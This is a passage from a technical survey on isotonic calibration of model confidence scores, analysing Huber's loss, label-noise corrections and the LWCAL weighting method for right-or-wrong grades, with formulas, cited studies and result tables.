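However, these losses are not convex. In the example, the biweight has a second low point at 0.00, where the zero fits perfectly and the other four scores are too far away to affect the fit. An algorithm that only moves downhill could stop there, and PAV's argument for merging no longer holds. Lim instead restricts the fitted values to a fine grid. Dynamic programming then finds the best non-decreasing fit on the grid in time proportional to the number of answers times the number of grid values. Lim's own algorithm starts with a coarse grid and discards regions that can't contain the best solution.

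Lim tested the method on 1,000 points, with 5% to 50% flipped to the opposite side of 0.5. On the finest grid, it was about nine to ten times faster than plain dynamic programming at the higher levels of corruption, and faster still at low ones. The test measured computing time, not how close the fits came to the true line. Better computation also doesn't resolve the original dilemma, because if the zero is a real failure, a loss that ignores it gives 0.80, even further from the expected score of 0.64 than Huber's 0.775.

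### What skewed outcomes do to the target

Álvarez and Yohai's assumption of symmetric errors rules out this dilemma, but graded scores often violate it. An answer with an expected score of 0.9 can score as much as 0.9 below that value but only 0.1 above it. When errors are skewed, the mean and the Huber value differ, and more data do not remove the difference. If one answer in five scored zero and the rest scored about 0.80 in a set of a million, Huber's loss with δ = 0.1 would give about 0.775, while the mean would be about 0.64.

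Feng and Wu (2020), in *A Statistical Learning Assessment of Huber Regression*, prove by counterexample that a method that minimises Huber's loss can converge to the wrong curve. In their example, the noise has mean zero but a longer tail on one side. For any fixed threshold, the function that minimises the expected Huber loss then differs from the true mean by the same non-zero constant at every input.

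Huber's loss would tend to bias a calibration map upward at high confidence and downward at low confidence. Suppose that at high confidence 90% of answers score 0.95 and 10% score 0.45, for an expected score of 0.90. With δ = 0.1, the Huber value is 0.939. If at low confidence 90% of answers score 0.05 and 10% score 0.55, the expected score is 0.10 and the Huber value is 0.061. The map would be too extreme at both ends, which is the fault that calibration often has to correct. A developer who wants the typical score might accept this, but a decision that weighs costs against expected quality needs the mean.

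Feng and Wu reduce the bias by letting the threshold grow with the sample size. They show that the bias shrinks towards zero at a rate that depends on how heavy the tails are. This works well for incomes or insurance claims, where errors have no upper limit and even a large threshold limits the influence of the most extreme ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, a growing threshold soon exceeds the largest error in the data, and after that the fit is ordinary isotonic regression.

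## Mathematical results on Huber's loss for right-or-wrong labels

Most evaluation items, such as multiple-choice questions and software patches checked by tests, give no partial credit. Each grade is 0 or 1, so no error can exceed 1, and a grading mistake can't stand out by its size as it often does among scores with partial credit. If a model is right 95% of the time at some level of confidence, every wrong answer there has a grade 0.95 below the block's value, and so does every right answer marked wrong by mistake. Huber's loss depends only on the size of the error, so it is the same for both.

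### The Huber value of a block

Take a block in which a share π of the answers are right, and let *m* be the block's value. Each right answer pulls *m* upward with a force equal to its error, 1 − *m*, or to δ if the error is larger than δ. Each wrong answer pulls it downward with a force of *m*, or δ if that is smaller. The Huber value is the *m* at which the two sides balance:

$$\pi\,\min(\delta,\,1-m)\;=\;(1-\pi)\,\min(\delta,\,m).$$

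The solution, written *T*(π), depends on the grades only through π. It follows directly from this equation once we know which of the two caps applies.

If δ is 1 or more, neither cap ever applies. The equation becomes π(1 − *m*) = (1 − π)*m*, so *T*(π) = π and Huber's loss gives the ordinary block mean. For δ between 1/2 and 1, the solution has three parts:

$$T(\pi)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\delta\,\pi}{1-\pi} & \pi<1-\delta\\[8pt] \pi & 1-\delta\le\pi\le\delta\\[4pt] 1-\dfrac{\delta\,(1-\pi)}{\pi} & \pi>\delta.\end{cases}$$

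When a block's mean is in the middle range, all errors are within the threshold and the block's value stays at its mean. Above that range, Huber's loss limits the influence of the wrong answers, so the value rises above the mean. Below that range, it limits the influence of the right answers, so the value falls below the mean.

When δ is less than 1/2, the middle range disappears. The first formula holds for every π below 1/2 and the last for every π above 1/2. The value approaches δ as π rises toward 1/2 and 1 − δ as π falls toward 1/2, so the two formulas don't meet. At exactly 1/2, the two pulls cancel for any *m* between δ and 1 − δ, so all these values are equally good.

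These cases agree with general results on the minimiser of Huber's loss. Taggart (2021), in *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss*, calls this minimiser the "Huber mean" and proves that it tends to the median as the threshold δ shrinks and to the mean as δ grows. As with graded scores, the ambiguity can arise only when the outcomes are more than 2δ apart. Zeros and ones are 1 apart, so δ must be below 1/2.

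The table gives *T*(π) for blocks in which at least half the answers are right. The values for other blocks follow from *T*(1 − π) = 1 − *T*(π).

| Observed accuracy π | δ ≥ 1 | δ = 0.8 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.25 | δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.667 | 0.833 | 0.933 |
| 0.70 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.786 | 0.893 | 0.957 |
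| 0.80 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.875 | 0.938 | 0.975 |
| 0.90 | 0.900 | 0.911 | 0.944 | 0.972 | 0.989 |
| 0.95 | 0.950 | 0.958 | 0.974 | 0.987 | 0.995 |

Huber's loss moves every value it changes towards 0 or 1. In the upper range, the error rate implied by the map is the observed error rate times δ/π. With δ = 0.5, a block with 10% wrong answers (π = 0.9) gets an implied error rate of 5.6%, however much data there is.

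As δ shrinks to zero, the fit becomes a majority vote, in which each block gets 1 if most of its answers are right and 0 if most are wrong. Brehmer and Gneiting (2018) show in *Properization* that under absolute error, which corresponds to this limit, the best forecast of a yes-or-no event is 1 if its true probability is above 1/2 and 0 if it is below.

### Why the loss is improper

Huber's loss with δ below 1 is not a proper scoring rule, because its expected value can be lowest at an overconfident forecast rather than at the true probability. If a type of question has a true accuracy of 0.9 and δ is 0.5, forecasting 0.9 gives an expected loss of 0.0370, while forecasting 0.944 gives 0.0361.

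There is a quick test for any differentiable loss. Let $\ell_1(q)$ be the loss for a right answer with forecast *q* and $\ell_0(q)$ the loss for a wrong one. Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Composite Binary Losses*, present the theorem that the loss is proper exactly when

$$\frac{-\ell_1'(q)}{1-q}=\frac{\ell_0'(q)}{q}\ \ge 0\qquad\text{for all } q \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

For half the squared error, both sides equal 1. For Huber's loss with δ = 0.5 and *q* = 0.9, the left side is 0.1/0.1 = 1 and the right side is 0.5/0.9 = 0.56.

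The distortion can lead to worse decisions. The help-desk bot loses four points for sending a wrong answer and one point for holding back a right one, so it should send answers that have at least a 0.8 probability of being right. A Huber map with δ = 0.5 assigns a probability of 0.8 to a block when only 71.4% of its answers are right. In a block with 75% accuracy, the bot would therefore send every answer and lose an average of 0.25 × 4 = 1 point per answer, although it would lose only 0.75 by holding them all back.

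Taggart reports that the Australian Bureau of Meteorology compared forecasts of the probability of rain by the Brier score, and forecasts of maximum temperature by Huber's loss with a threshold of 3°C. The bureau used Huber's loss for temperature because it expected the public to see a 9°C error as not much worse than an 8°C error. Probability forecasts of a yes-or-no event have no comparable range of large errors.

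### The blocks stay the same

With right-or-wrong grades, Huber's loss can't change which answers belong to a block, apart from a harmless ambiguity at 1/2, although it can with graded scores. Because *T* is increasing, the block with the higher accuracy also has the higher Huber value, so PAV makes the same merges and only assigns a different value to each block.

The min-max formula gives a proof that covers the whole fit at once. Write $\hat r_\ell$ for the ordinary fitted value of answer ℓ and $\bar y_{i:j}$ for the accuracy of the run from answer *i* to answer *j*. As in the estimator of Álvarez and Yohai, the Huber value of each run takes the place of its average. Jordan and colleagues include the minimiser of Huber's loss among the block values for which this gives an optimal fit. For zeros and ones, the Huber value of a run is $T(\bar y_{i:j})$, so the Huber fit is

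$$\hat m_\ell=\max_{i\le\ell}\ \min_{j\ge\ell}\ T(\bar y_{i:j})\;=\;T\Bigl(\max_{i\le\ell}\ \min_{j\ge\ell}\ \bar y_{i:j}\Bigr)=T(\hat r_\ell).$$

The middle step uses only that *T* is increasing, since applying an increasing function to a list of numbers doesn't change which one is smallest or largest. Because *T* is strictly increasing, blocks with different accuracies also get different Huber values. A developer can therefore run ordinary isotonic regression and apply *T* to each fitted value to get the Huber fit without special software.

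A block with accuracy exactly 1/2 needs separate treatment when δ is below 1/2, because *T* is then the interval from δ to 1 − δ. Let $T^-$ equal δ at 1/2, and let $T^+$ equal 1 − δ there. Both functions are strictly increasing, so the same argument applies to each. Jordan and colleagues prove that the two resulting fits are optimal and that every other optimal fit lies between them. All optimal fits therefore agree outside the blocks with accuracy 1/2.

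The fit may even contain steps inside such a block. Suppose again that the model had rounded the 0.65 in the ten-answer example to 0.70. The answers from 0.55 to 0.85 then form three neighbouring groups, each half right, and the ordinary fit gives 1/2 to all of them. With δ = 0.1, giving the groups 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 produces the same Huber's loss as giving them all 1/2. The way a team's software breaks ties could therefore determine which map it gets from the same grades. Choosing the midpoint of the tied values, 1/2, restores the ordinary blocks.

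Brehmer and Gneiting's work offers another route to the result. They show that any loss becomes a proper scoring rule if the scorer first replaces each forecast with the best response to it. Applied to Huber's loss, with *y* for the grade and *p* for the forecast, this gives the rule

$$S^*(p,y)=\rho_\delta\bigl(y-T(p)\bigr).$$

For δ of at least 1/2, each possible value *m* equals *T*(*p*) for exactly one *p*, so minimising Huber's loss over non-decreasing values of *m* is the same problem as minimising *S*\* over non-decreasing values of *p*. Since *S*\* is proper, the ordinary fit solves this problem, and applying *T* to that fit gives the Huber fit.

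### Proper losses share one fit

This second route uses the fact that every proper loss, not only the Brier score and log loss, gives the same isotonic fit. Brümmer and du Preez (2013), in *The PAV algorithm optimizes binary proper scoring rules*, proved this for yes-or-no outcomes, even when the loss is not convex.

The non-convex rules include the most practical one, the cost of acting whenever a probability exceeds a fixed cutoff. This cost jumps at the cutoff and is flat on either side, so proofs that rely on convexity do not cover it. Brümmer and du Preez use a weaker property, that the expected cost under any proper rule never falls as the forecast moves away from the true probability. This is enough to justify PAV's merges. The ordinary fit therefore has the lowest total cost of any non-decreasing map on the calibration set, whether the cutoff is 0.5, 0.8 or 0.95. A team can fit the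 map without knowing the costs of its future users.

*Isotonic Distributional Regression* (2019) extends the result to partially ordered inputs, where some pairs of items have no known order. *Improving Multi-Class Calibration through Normalization-Aware Isotonic Techniques* (2025) restates it with a separate weight for each item.

The expected Huber loss of a block also rises on both sides of its minimum, so PAV works for it too. But the minimum is at *T*(π) instead of π, so the fit loses two useful properties that it has under squared loss. The first is that the fitted values in each block add up to the number of right answers. Wüthrich and Ziegel (2023), in *Isotonic Recalibration under a Low Signal-to-Noise Ratio*, explain that insurers want this property because each group of customers then pays for its own claims. Suppose 10% of a group will make a claim of fixed size. A Huber fit with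 δ = 0.5 would set their premium as if 5.6% would, and customers in other groups would have to cover the rest.

The other property concerns the gap between the number of right answers in a run of neighbouring answers and the sum of their fitted probabilities. Gao and colleagues prove that the squared-loss isotonic fit minimises the largest such gap over all runs. In the ten-answer example, the largest gap is 0.667 for the squared-loss fit and 0.75 for the Huber fit with δ = 0.5.

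### Undoing the distortion

Since *T* is strictly increasing, one can reverse it. For a Huber value *m* above both δ and 1 − δ, the observed accuracy was

$$\pi=\frac{\delta}{1-m+\delta}.$$

With δ = 0.5, a Huber value of 0.667 converts back to 0.5/0.833 = 0.6. This conversion is an instance of a general correction. In *Calm Composite Losses*, Bao and Charoenphakdee (2025) found several improper losses in use and showed that a suitable function could map their outputs to true class probabilities. *Consistency and Finite Sample Behavior of Binary Class Probability Estimation* (2019) identifies that function as the inverse of the one (here *T*) that maps each probability to the output with the lowest expected loss.

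For an isotonic map, the correction returns the ordinary fit, so the Huber fit contains no extra information about which grades are wrong. This result does not extend to a curve with a fixed shape, such as the one in Platt scaling. Jordan and colleagues point out that the best parameters of such a curve generally change with the loss, even among losses whose expected value is minimized by the mean. Fitting a logistic curve with Huber's loss and then correcting it could therefore give a different map from the ordinary fit, for better or worse.

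### One flipped grade

Suppose the grader in the ten-answer example marks the answer at 0.95 as wrong. Under squared loss, that answer first merges with the one at 0.90, giving a value of 1/2. This is below the 2/3 of the block to its left, so the two blocks merge, and the five answers from 0.70 to 0.95 share the value 3/5. The answer at 0.99 keeps its value of 1. Applying *T* with δ = 0.5 to the squared-loss fits from before and after the label change gives the corresponding Huber fits.

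| Confidence | Squared loss, before | Squared loss, after | Huber, before | Huber, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.55 to 0.65 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.750 | 0.667 |
| 0.90 and 0.95 | 1 | 0.600 | 1 | 0.667 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The flipped grade lowers the value at 0.95 from 1 to 0.6 under squared loss and to 0.667 under Huber's loss. The drop is modestly smaller under Huber's loss because that loss gives 0.667 to any block with 60% of its answers graded right, even if every grade is correct. For the answers from 0.70 to 0.85, the flip lowers the value by 0.083 under Huber's loss, compared with 0.067 under squared loss.

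The slope of *T* explains both effects:

$$T'(\pi)=\begin{cases}\delta/(1-\pi)^2 & \pi<\min(1-\delta,\,\tfrac12)\\[2pt] 1 & 1-\delta<\pi<\delta\\[2pt] \delta/\pi^2 & \pi>\max(\delta,\,\tfrac12).\end{cases}$$

If flipping a label changes a block's accuracy π by a small amount, the Huber value changes by about *T*′(π) times that amount. The flip has less effect than under squared loss when π is above √δ or below 1 − √δ. With δ = 0.5, these limits are 0.71 and 0.29, and between them the flip has more effect, up to twice as much near 1/2. For example, at this δ, going from 19 right answers to 18 in a block of 20 lowers the squared-loss value by 0.05 and the Huber value by 0.029. Going from 12 to 11 lowers the squared-loss value by 0.05 and the Huber value by 0.076.

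No threshold makes the fit more stable near the ends without making it less stable nearer the middle, because *T* runs from 0 at π = 0 to 1 at π = 1, so its average slope, counting any jump, is exactly 1. With δ = 0.8, the less stable zone above one half is narrow, from 0.80 to 0.89, but flipped labels near π = 1 still have 80% of their usual effect. With δ at or below 1/4, the slope never exceeds 1, and all the instability is in the jump. For example, in a block of 21 answers with 11 right, δ = 0.1 gives a value of 0.91. If one of those 11 is graded 0 instead, the value falls to 0.09, whereas the ordinary fit would move only from 0.52 to 0.48.

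A developer can measure how much a fit depends on single grades without changing the loss. In *Venn-Abers Predictors*, Vovk and Petej (2014) fit the data twice, adding the new answer with grade 0 the first time and grade 1 the second, and report both fitted values for that answer. If all the items are independent draws from one distribution, the value fitted with the answer's true grade is perfectly calibrated, but nobody knows in advance which of the two it is. For a new answer at 0.95 in the example, with the confidence scores held fixed, the two values are 0.667 and 1. The width of that interval shows that the top of the map rests on few answers. Under Huber's loss with δ = 0.5, the values would be 0.75 and 1, a narrower interval from the same data.

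### Random flips in a large set

One flip in ten answers is mostly a problem of small numbers. Flips also bias the fit in a large set. If each grade has the same chance α of being reversed, a true accuracy η produces a share

$$\eta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\eta+\alpha\,(1-\eta)$$

of answers marked right. Reid and Williamson use this expression to show that strictly proper losses are not robust to random flips: their best forecast moves from η to $\eta_\alpha$, which is closer to 1/2. Huber's loss pushes values away from 1/2, so the two distortions partly cancel. The table shows the values that each fit approaches with unlimited data when 5% of grades are flipped and δ is 0.5.

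| True accuracy | Squared loss | Huber's loss, δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.590 | 0.653 |
| 0.70 | 0.680 | 0.765 |
| 0.80 | 0.770 | 0.851 |
| 0.90 | 0.860 | 0.919 |
| 0.95 | 0.905 | 0.948 |
| 0.99 | 0.941 | 0.969 |

Above a true accuracy of about 0.86, the Huber fit is closer to the truth than the squared-loss fit, and at 0.95 it is almost exactly right. This range, which includes a model that is right nine times in ten, is the best case for using Huber's loss on right-or-wrong grades. But the match depends on the flip rate: if no grades are flipped, squared loss is exact, and the Huber value at a true accuracy of 0.95 is 0.974. At a true accuracy of 0.70, the Huber value is too high by 0.065 even with the flips, while the squared-loss value is too low by only 0.02. A developer who knows α can instead solve the equation for η, which corrects the estimate at every level of accuracy.

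With enough data, random flips don't change the majority vote as long as α is below 1/2, because they never move $\eta_\alpha$ to the other side of 1/2. Majority voting is robust in this limited sense because it ignores the difference between 55% and 99% accuracy, which is most of what calibration is supposed to measure.

### Setting the threshold from the data

The threshold determines the size of all these effects. It is usually set to a multiple of the errors' spread, but this method fails when the labels are zeros and ones. Statisticians often measure the spread by the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of the errors from their own median, and multiply it by 1.48 to match the standard deviation for normal errors.

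In a block where 95% of answers are right, 95% of the errors under the ordinary fit are exactly 0.05. The median error is therefore 0.05 and the median distance from it is zero, which makes the MAD, and therefore the threshold, zero. This happens whenever more than half of the errors are equal.

Álvarez and Yohai suggest a variant, the median absolute error around an isotonic fit under absolute loss. For right-or-wrong grades, that fit is a majority vote within each block, so every answer that agrees with its block's majority has an error of zero. In the ten-answer example, eight of the ten errors are zero, so the median is again zero. The estimator in their simulations, which uses differences between neighbouring outcomes, also fails. With their settings, it has a positive solution only if more than three quarters of neighbouring pairs of grades differ. When grades are independent with accuracy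 π, the expected share of differing pairs is 2π(1 − π), which is at most a half.

Taking the median absolute error around the ordinary fit avoids a zero threshold in the 95% block, but the result is hardly better. The median is 0.05, which with the common multiple of 1.345 gives δ = 1.345 × 1.48 × 0.05, or about 0.10. Huber's loss then treats every wrong answer as an outlier and sets the block's value to 0.995, which implies an error rate of 0.5% instead of the observed 5%. This rule replaces any small error rate *e* with about 2*e*², so it understates the error rate by a larger factor when the model is more accurate.

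## Experiments with deliberately mislabelled calibration items

Researchers usually study how grading errors affect calibration by flipping some labels at random in a reliably labelled dataset, fitting a calibration map to the altered dataset and testing it on data with intact labels. Theory predicts many of their results because random errors change the target of the fit in a simple way.

### The target under label noise

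As before, let η be the true accuracy at some level of confidence and α the chance that the grader reverses a grade. Ordinary isotonic regression then approaches the share *q* of answers marked right, and anyone who knows α can recover η from it:

$$q=\alpha+(1-2\alpha)\,\eta,\qquad \eta=\frac{q-\alpha}{1-2\alpha}.$$

Graders often make one kind of error more than the other. Let *a* be the chance that a grader marks a wrong answer right, and *b* the chance that the grader marks a right answer right. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, use the more general pair

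$$q=a+(b-a)\,\eta,\qquad \eta=\frac{q-a}{b-a}.$$

Errors in a multiple-choice answer key are a common case of unequal mislabelling rates. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (Penso, 2025) analyses the case where a share ε of the keys is wrong and each wrong key points to one of the other options at random. When the key is wrong, a right answer is always marked wrong, but a wrong answer is marked right only if it matches the key. With four options and 5% wrong keys, the grader marks 5% of right answers wrong and only 1.7% of wrong answers right.

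The table shows the values each fit approaches with unlimited data under two kinds of noise. The Huber columns use δ = 0.5 and apply the function *T* to the ordinary fit.

| True accuracy | 5% random flips: ordinary | 5% random flips: Huber | 10% of right answers marked wrong: ordinary | 10% of right answers marked wrong: Huber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.770 | 0.851 | 0.720 | 0.806 |
| 0.95 | 0.905 | 0.948 | 0.855 | 0.915 |
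| 1.00 | 0.950 | 0.974 | 0.900 | 0.944 |

When the only errors are right answers marked wrong, the Huber value happens to match the true accuracy at around 0.80 instead of around 0.95, and at 0.95 it is too low. Huber's loss doesn't adjust to the kind of noise, so a developer couldn't know where the match falls without knowing the error rates. If those rates are known, the inverse formula recovers all three true accuracies in both cases.

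The correction for flipped labels is an increasing linear function, so it changes the values of the blocks in an isotonic fit but not their boundaries. If 46 of the 50 answers in a block are marked "right", the uncorrected value is 0.92, and correcting for 5% flips gives 0.967. Assuming 10% flips instead gives 1.025, which the developer would have to reduce to 1. An impossible value like this can mean that the assumed flip rate is too high, though chance alone can produce one in a small block.

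*Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (Olmin and Lindsten, 2021) proves the corresponding results for any number of classes and for noise whose rate varies between inputs. As long as the true label remains the most likely one, the noisy and true probabilities are highest for the same class, so this noise need not reduce accuracy. But the noisy probabilities are less certain on average and are not calibrated to the true labels. In one demonstration, a small neural network trained with 20% flipped labels had an accuracy of 0.984 on clean test data, compared with 0.992 without the flips. Its stated uncertainty was clearly higher with the flips.

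They also prove that no loss is strictly proper if this kind of noise leaves its best forecast unchanged. A strictly proper loss has its lowest expected value only at the true probability. Absolute error is one example of a loss that the noise doesn't affect in this way, since its best forecast is the majority label. Huber's loss with δ = 0.5 is not strictly proper either, and flips can still change its best forecast.

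In a small group of answers, an estimate's chance variation matters as much as its bias. With 20 answers, a true accuracy of 0.95 and 5% random label flips, the typical error (root mean squared error) is about 0.080 for the ordinary share, 0.064 for the corrected share capped at 1, and 0.043 for the Huber value. Huber's loss does best because it also reduces chance variation near an accuracy of 1. At a true accuracy of 0.70, the order reverses, with errors of 0.106, 0.116 and 0.132. The corrected share does worse than the ordinary share there because dividing by 1 − 2α = 0.9 increases the chance variation by a ninth, which outweighs the small bias it removes. With 200 answers, the corrected share beats the ordinary share at both levels, though only slightly at 0.70 (0.037 against 0.039), where Huber's error is still 0.072.

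### Early work on robust calibration

*Robust Probabilistic Calibration* (Rüping, 2006) showed that outliers affect both isotonic regression and Platt scaling, which an earlier comparative study had found to be the most effective calibration methods for a wide range of classifiers. Rüping then combined calibration with methods from robust statistics and reported significantly better results. According to *Probability Calibration Trees* (2018), the method he modified was Platt scaling. His improvement is therefore evidence about a curve with a fixed shape, for which a different loss can change the fit in ways that no later correction would undo, and it doesn't carry over to an isotonic fit.

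No published experiment appears to have fitted an isotonic calibration map with Huber's loss to right-or-wrong labels containing deliberate errors. The closest work is about computation. Luss and Rosset made isotonic regression with Huber's loss practical for large problems, but they altered a car's fuel economy rather than a label. *Efficient, Anytime Algorithms for Calibration with Isotonic Regression under Strictly Convex Losses* (2021) covers calibration, but Huber's loss is linear, and so not strictly convex, when errors exceed δ. The Huber fit is *T* applied to the ordinary one, so the fitted values from an ordinary isotonic experiment can partly replace the missing experiment by letting anyone calculate what Huber's loss would have given.

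### Giving suspicious labels less weight

A more recent proposal keeps squared loss and changes the weights. Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *LWCAL*, reduce the influence of any calibration item whose label contradicts the model's own score. Their method, also called LWCAL, starts with the log loss $\ell_i$ of each item, which is large when the model gave the recorded label a low probability. With *m* for the median of these losses and *s* for their median absolute deviation, the weight is

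$$w_i=\text{clip}\left(\sigma\!\left(-\frac{\ell_i-m}{1.4826\,s}\right),\,0.05,\,1\right),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

An item with the median loss gets a weight of 0.5. The weight falls as the loss rises, but clipping keeps it at 0.05 or more, so no item drops out. PAV then fits the map with these weights. The method needs neither clean labels nor an estimate of the noise rate.

Suppose that *m* is 0.20 and *s* is 0.10 in a set of graded answers. An answer with a confidence score of 0.95 has a log loss of 0.05 and a weight of 0.73 if the grader marked it right, or a loss of 3.00 and a weight of 0.05 if the grader marked it wrong. In a group of such answers with a true accuracy of 0.95 and 20% of grades flipped at random, the grader marks 77% right. The weighted share marked right is 0.98, which is much closer to the true accuracy. With perfect grades, however, the same weights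 would raise the share from 0.95 to 0.996.

LWCAL thus pushes fitted values outwards, as Huber's loss does. Huber's loss moves a block towards the majority grade, whereas LWCAL moves it towards the model's original confidence.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on nine binary classification tasks with tabular data. Six came from standard scikit-learn data sets on tumours, wines, handwritten digits and irises, with 150 to 1,797 items each, and three were synthetic. The main classifier was a random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees. Its predicted probability of the positive class served as the confidence score. The researchers flipped labels at four rates and in two ways, either equally for both classes or more often for positives than for negatives, but left the test labels clean. With six random seeds, this made 9 × 4 × 2 × 6 = 432 noisy runs.

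The table gives the averages at each noise rate. "Gated" is a variant that moves back towards the raw score when too many labels contradict the model.

| Method | ECE: 10% noise | ECE: 20% | ECE: 30% | ECE: 40% | Log loss: 10% noise | Log loss: 20% | Log loss: 30% | Log loss: 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.158 | 0.197 | 0.212 | 0.185 | 0.298 | 0.381 | 0.479 | 0.594 |
| Plain isotonic | 0.085 | 0.151 | 0.188 | 0.166 | 0.243 | 0.347 | 0.485 | 0.620 |
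| LWCAL | 0.053 | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.198 | 0.223 | 0.279 | 0.432 | 0.700 |
| Gated | 0.053 | 0.075 | 0.159 | 0.200 | 0.223 | 0.278 | 0.442 | 0.640 |

Over all 432 runs, the ECE was 0.188 for the raw forest, 0.147 for plain isotonic regression, 0.113 for LWCAL and 0.122 for the gated variant. LWCAL has a large advantage at 10% and 20% noise, but at 40% it is worse than the raw scores and plain isotonic regression on both measures.

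The kind of noise matters as much as the amount. When the noise flipped labels equally in both directions, LWCAL cut the ECE to 0.080, from 0.151 for plain isotonic regression. When the noise mostly turned positives into negatives, LWCAL's ECE was 0.146, no better than the 0.144 of plain isotonic regression, and its log loss was worse (0.450 against 0.414). The second result is more worrying for anyone grading a language model, because a marking script that rejects right answers for unexpected wording makes this kind of one-sided error.

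The gated variant measures the share *d* of items whose label disagrees with the model's own decision at a cutoff of 0.5. Below 29% it uses the LWCAL map, above 41% it returns the raw score, and in between it mixes the two. Under one-sided noise, it had a lower ECE than plain isotonic regression (0.132) and a slightly lower log loss (0.410). When *d* reaches 41%, Liu and colleagues advise auditing the labels before setting any new decision threshold. They also warn that *d* does not estimate the noise rate. For a language model, the difference could be serious. If a model gives every answer a confidence above 0.5 but only 60% of its answers are right, *d* is 40% even when every grade is correct. The gate would then leave the scores almost unchanged, although they clearly need correction.

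LWCAL had a lower ECE than the raw forest on eight of the nine data sets, and the gated variant had a lower log loss on seven. The clearest failure was on a synthetic task with 72 mostly uninformative variables, where the forest's scores were weak, so a score that contradicted a label was weak evidence that the label was wrong. On the 150-item iris data set, the gated variant's log loss rose from 0.399 to 0.441, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the small and variable calibration set. The improvement also depended on the classifier. At 20% to 30% noise, LWCAL lowered log loss from 0.432 to 0.363 for a random forest, but only from 0.461 to 0.457 for gradient boosting.

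Two features of the design probably make the method look better than it is. The reported averages leave out the runs with clean labels, where the weights can only distort the fit. The forests were also trained on labels with the same rate of noise, which by Olmin and Lindsten's result tends to pull probabilities towards the middle, so a method that pushes them outwards has an advantage. This can't be the whole explanation, because Liu and colleagues describe the raw forest as overconfident in several bins of a representative sample. Their confidence intervals for the gated variant's gains over isotonic regression exclude zero, but the runs they resampled all come from nine data sets, so the intervals give little indication of how the variant would perform on other data sets.

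### When the confident errors are real

The main objection to all such weighting is that a high-confidence answer marked wrong may actually be wrong. Users most need to know about these errors, because the confidence score gives no warning of them.

How often this happens depends on the model's error rate as well as the grader's. Among answers marked wrong, the share that really are wrong is

$$\frac{(1-\eta)(1-\alpha)}{1-q}.$$

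If a model's true accuracy is 0.95 and 5% of labels are flipped at random, half of the answers marked wrong are real errors. The share rises to 84% if only 1% of labels are flipped, and to 83% if 5% are flipped but true accuracy is 0.80. Most of the answers marked wrong are labelling mistakes only when the flip rate exceeds the model's true error rate.

This determines how much weight an answer marked wrong should get, relative to one marked right, for the weighted share to equal the true accuracy. With 5% of labels flipped and a true accuracy of 0.95, the correct weight is 0.5. LWCAL's weight in the example above was about a fifteenth. At a true accuracy of 0.60, the correct weight is 0.96, so there is little reason to down-weight these answers.

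An overconfident model would fare worst. Suppose the help-desk bot gives a group of answers a confidence of 0.95, only 60% of them are right, and every grade is correct. Ordinary isotonic regression would return 0.60. The weights from the example would return 0.956, so the map would leave in place the overconfidence it was supposed to remove. With the bot's usual penalties of four points for sending a wrong answer and one point for holding back a right one, it would send these answers and lose an average of 1.6 points on each, compared with 0.6 for holding them back. Huber's loss with δ = 0.5 does less damage because it starts from the observed 60%. It returns 0.667, so the bot would still hold the answers back.

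In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) examined how often a label is wrong when language models contradict it. They had four models, each with four prompts, relabel 160 items from each of four data sets on factual consistency. When the models' combined label differed from the original, two of the researchers judged the item again without seeing either label. The original label was wrong in 28% to 62% of these disagreements, depending on the data set, and the models were wrong in the rest.

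Model confidence helps to separate label errors from model errors. When the models gave more than 95% probability to a different label, over two thirds of the original labels were wrong. Such disagreements are a good reason to recheck an item, but in up to a third of them the models were wrong. The models date from 2023 and 2024. With a more accurate model and equally bad labels, label errors would account for a larger share of these disagreements.

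Liu and colleagues also checked whether their weights might sacrifice valid items from the rarer class. The ECE within that class fell from 0.359 with plain isotonic regression to 0.302 with LWCAL, but the gap between the two classes grew from 0.153 to 0.223. Removing the most contradictory items before the isotonic fit raised the average log loss to 0.487, above the raw forest's 0.438. Neither result shows what happened to confident errors.

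Rechecking the suspicious items avoids the dilemma. In a group of 100 answers with a true accuracy of 0.95 and 5% flips, the grader marks about ten wrong, and carefully rechecking those ten would raise the observed accuracy from 0.905 to 0.9525. The small remaining excess comes from wrong answers that the grader marked right and that were not rechecked. At a true accuracy of 0.60, the recheck would cover about 41 answers and give an observed accuracy of 0.62. Liu and colleagues' experiment suggests how much better labels can help. Plain isotonic regression had an ECE of 0.057 and a log loss of 0.340 with an uncorrupted calibration set, compared with 0.113 and 0.409 for LWCAL with the noisy one.

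### Estimating the noise and removing it

Fitting a calibration map requires only the accuracy of each group of answers, so a developer can correct for noise without identifying the wrong labels. Penso used this to adapt temperature scaling to noisy labels. Temperature scaling divides a network's raw outputs by one fitted number, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. Penso sorted the answers into bins, used the inverse formula to correct each bin's accuracy, and chose the temperature that brought confidence closest to the corrected accuracies.

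His main tests used three sets of medical images and networks trained on clean labels. He gave 20% of the calibration items a random wrong label and assumed this rate was known. The table shows the results for one of the three networks, ResNet-50, measured with a version of ECE whose bins each hold the same number of items.

| Data | No calibration | Noisy labels | Noisy labels, corrected | Clean labels |
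|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.046 | 0.118 | 0.015 | 0.016 |
| Skin lesions | 0.035 | 0.188 | 0.030 | 0.020 |
| Colon tissue | 0.115 | 0.130 | 0.024 | 0.022 |

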